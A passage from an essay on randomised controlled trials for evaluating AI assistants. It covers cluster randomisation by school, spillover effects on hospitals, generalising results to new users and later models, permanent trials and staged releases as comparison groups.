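Assigning assistants by class requires about 1.5 times as many pupils as assigning them individually. It prevents much of the mixing, but some pupils have friends in other classes. Assigning by school prevents more of it but requires eleven times as many pupils as individual assignment. If $\rho$ were 0.005, which is plausible for a rare harm, a trial that assigned by school would need about 11,000 pupils in 22 schools for each assistant.

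Even randomising schools doesn't capture effects that pass through markets and public services. Suppose A is more cautious than B and each month sends an extra 1% of its users to an emergency department. In a trial with 3,000 users of A, this adds 30 visits a month, too few to noticeably lengthen waits. With 2 million users, it adds 20,000, and everyone may have to wait longer, including people who use B. The trial would overstate how much A protects people. Researchers can still use the trial to estimate the extra visits and ask hospitals how many they could absorb.

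### New users, new tasks and later models

Reweighting can adjust a trial's result for a new mix of users if the trial included every group and recorded the traits that matter. New tasks are harder, because a trial in which people ask for homework help contains no information about what happens when they are suicidal.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers state where their findings should not be applied. It offers a template in which each claim names the population, task, form of AI access, comparison and period. A ranking that states only "Claude is safer than Grok" would not meet this standard. The guidelines combine established rules from several fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials.

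People also get better at using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects complete novices to gain little from it at first and more after six months of practice. Another points out that safety studies often confuse how well people use a model today with how well they might use it a few years after its release. A trial of beginners may miss benefits and harms that come with experience. Researchers can measure skill at the start and compare the rankings for beginners and experienced users, which gives some indication of how the ranking might change as people gain experience.

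Reweighting can't produce an estimate for a model that didn't exist during the trial, because nobody could have been assigned to it. Rankings of nurses also go out of date, but more slowly, because nurses work for decades. The persuasion experiments give a little evidence on how well a ranking carries over to later models. Claude came first overall both with Sonnet 4 in August 2025 and with Sonnet 4.5 in November, but Google's and OpenAI's models changed places. One pair of experiments can't show how stable such rankings usually are.

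A benchmark can rank a new model within hours, but a trial has to recruit new people, as one interviewee noted. A permanent trial would reduce the delay. Researchers would keep enrolling participants, add each new version as an arm and drop the versions that companies withdraw. They would also keep one pinned model throughout as a common comparison for later versions. A change in the pinned model's results would show that users or circumstances had changed. Because each version would be available for only a few months, the trial would work best for common harms that appear quickly.

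Companies could provide some of this evidence with little extra effort. One interviewee said that companies often release products in stages because they can't give a new system to everyone at once. If the order is random or depends only on something like server capacity, people still waiting can serve as a comparison group, much as the Copenhagen nurses' workloads created one. The comparison ends once everyone has the new version, so a release spread over two weeks could reveal a rise in bad medical advice but would be too short to reveal a rise in dependence.
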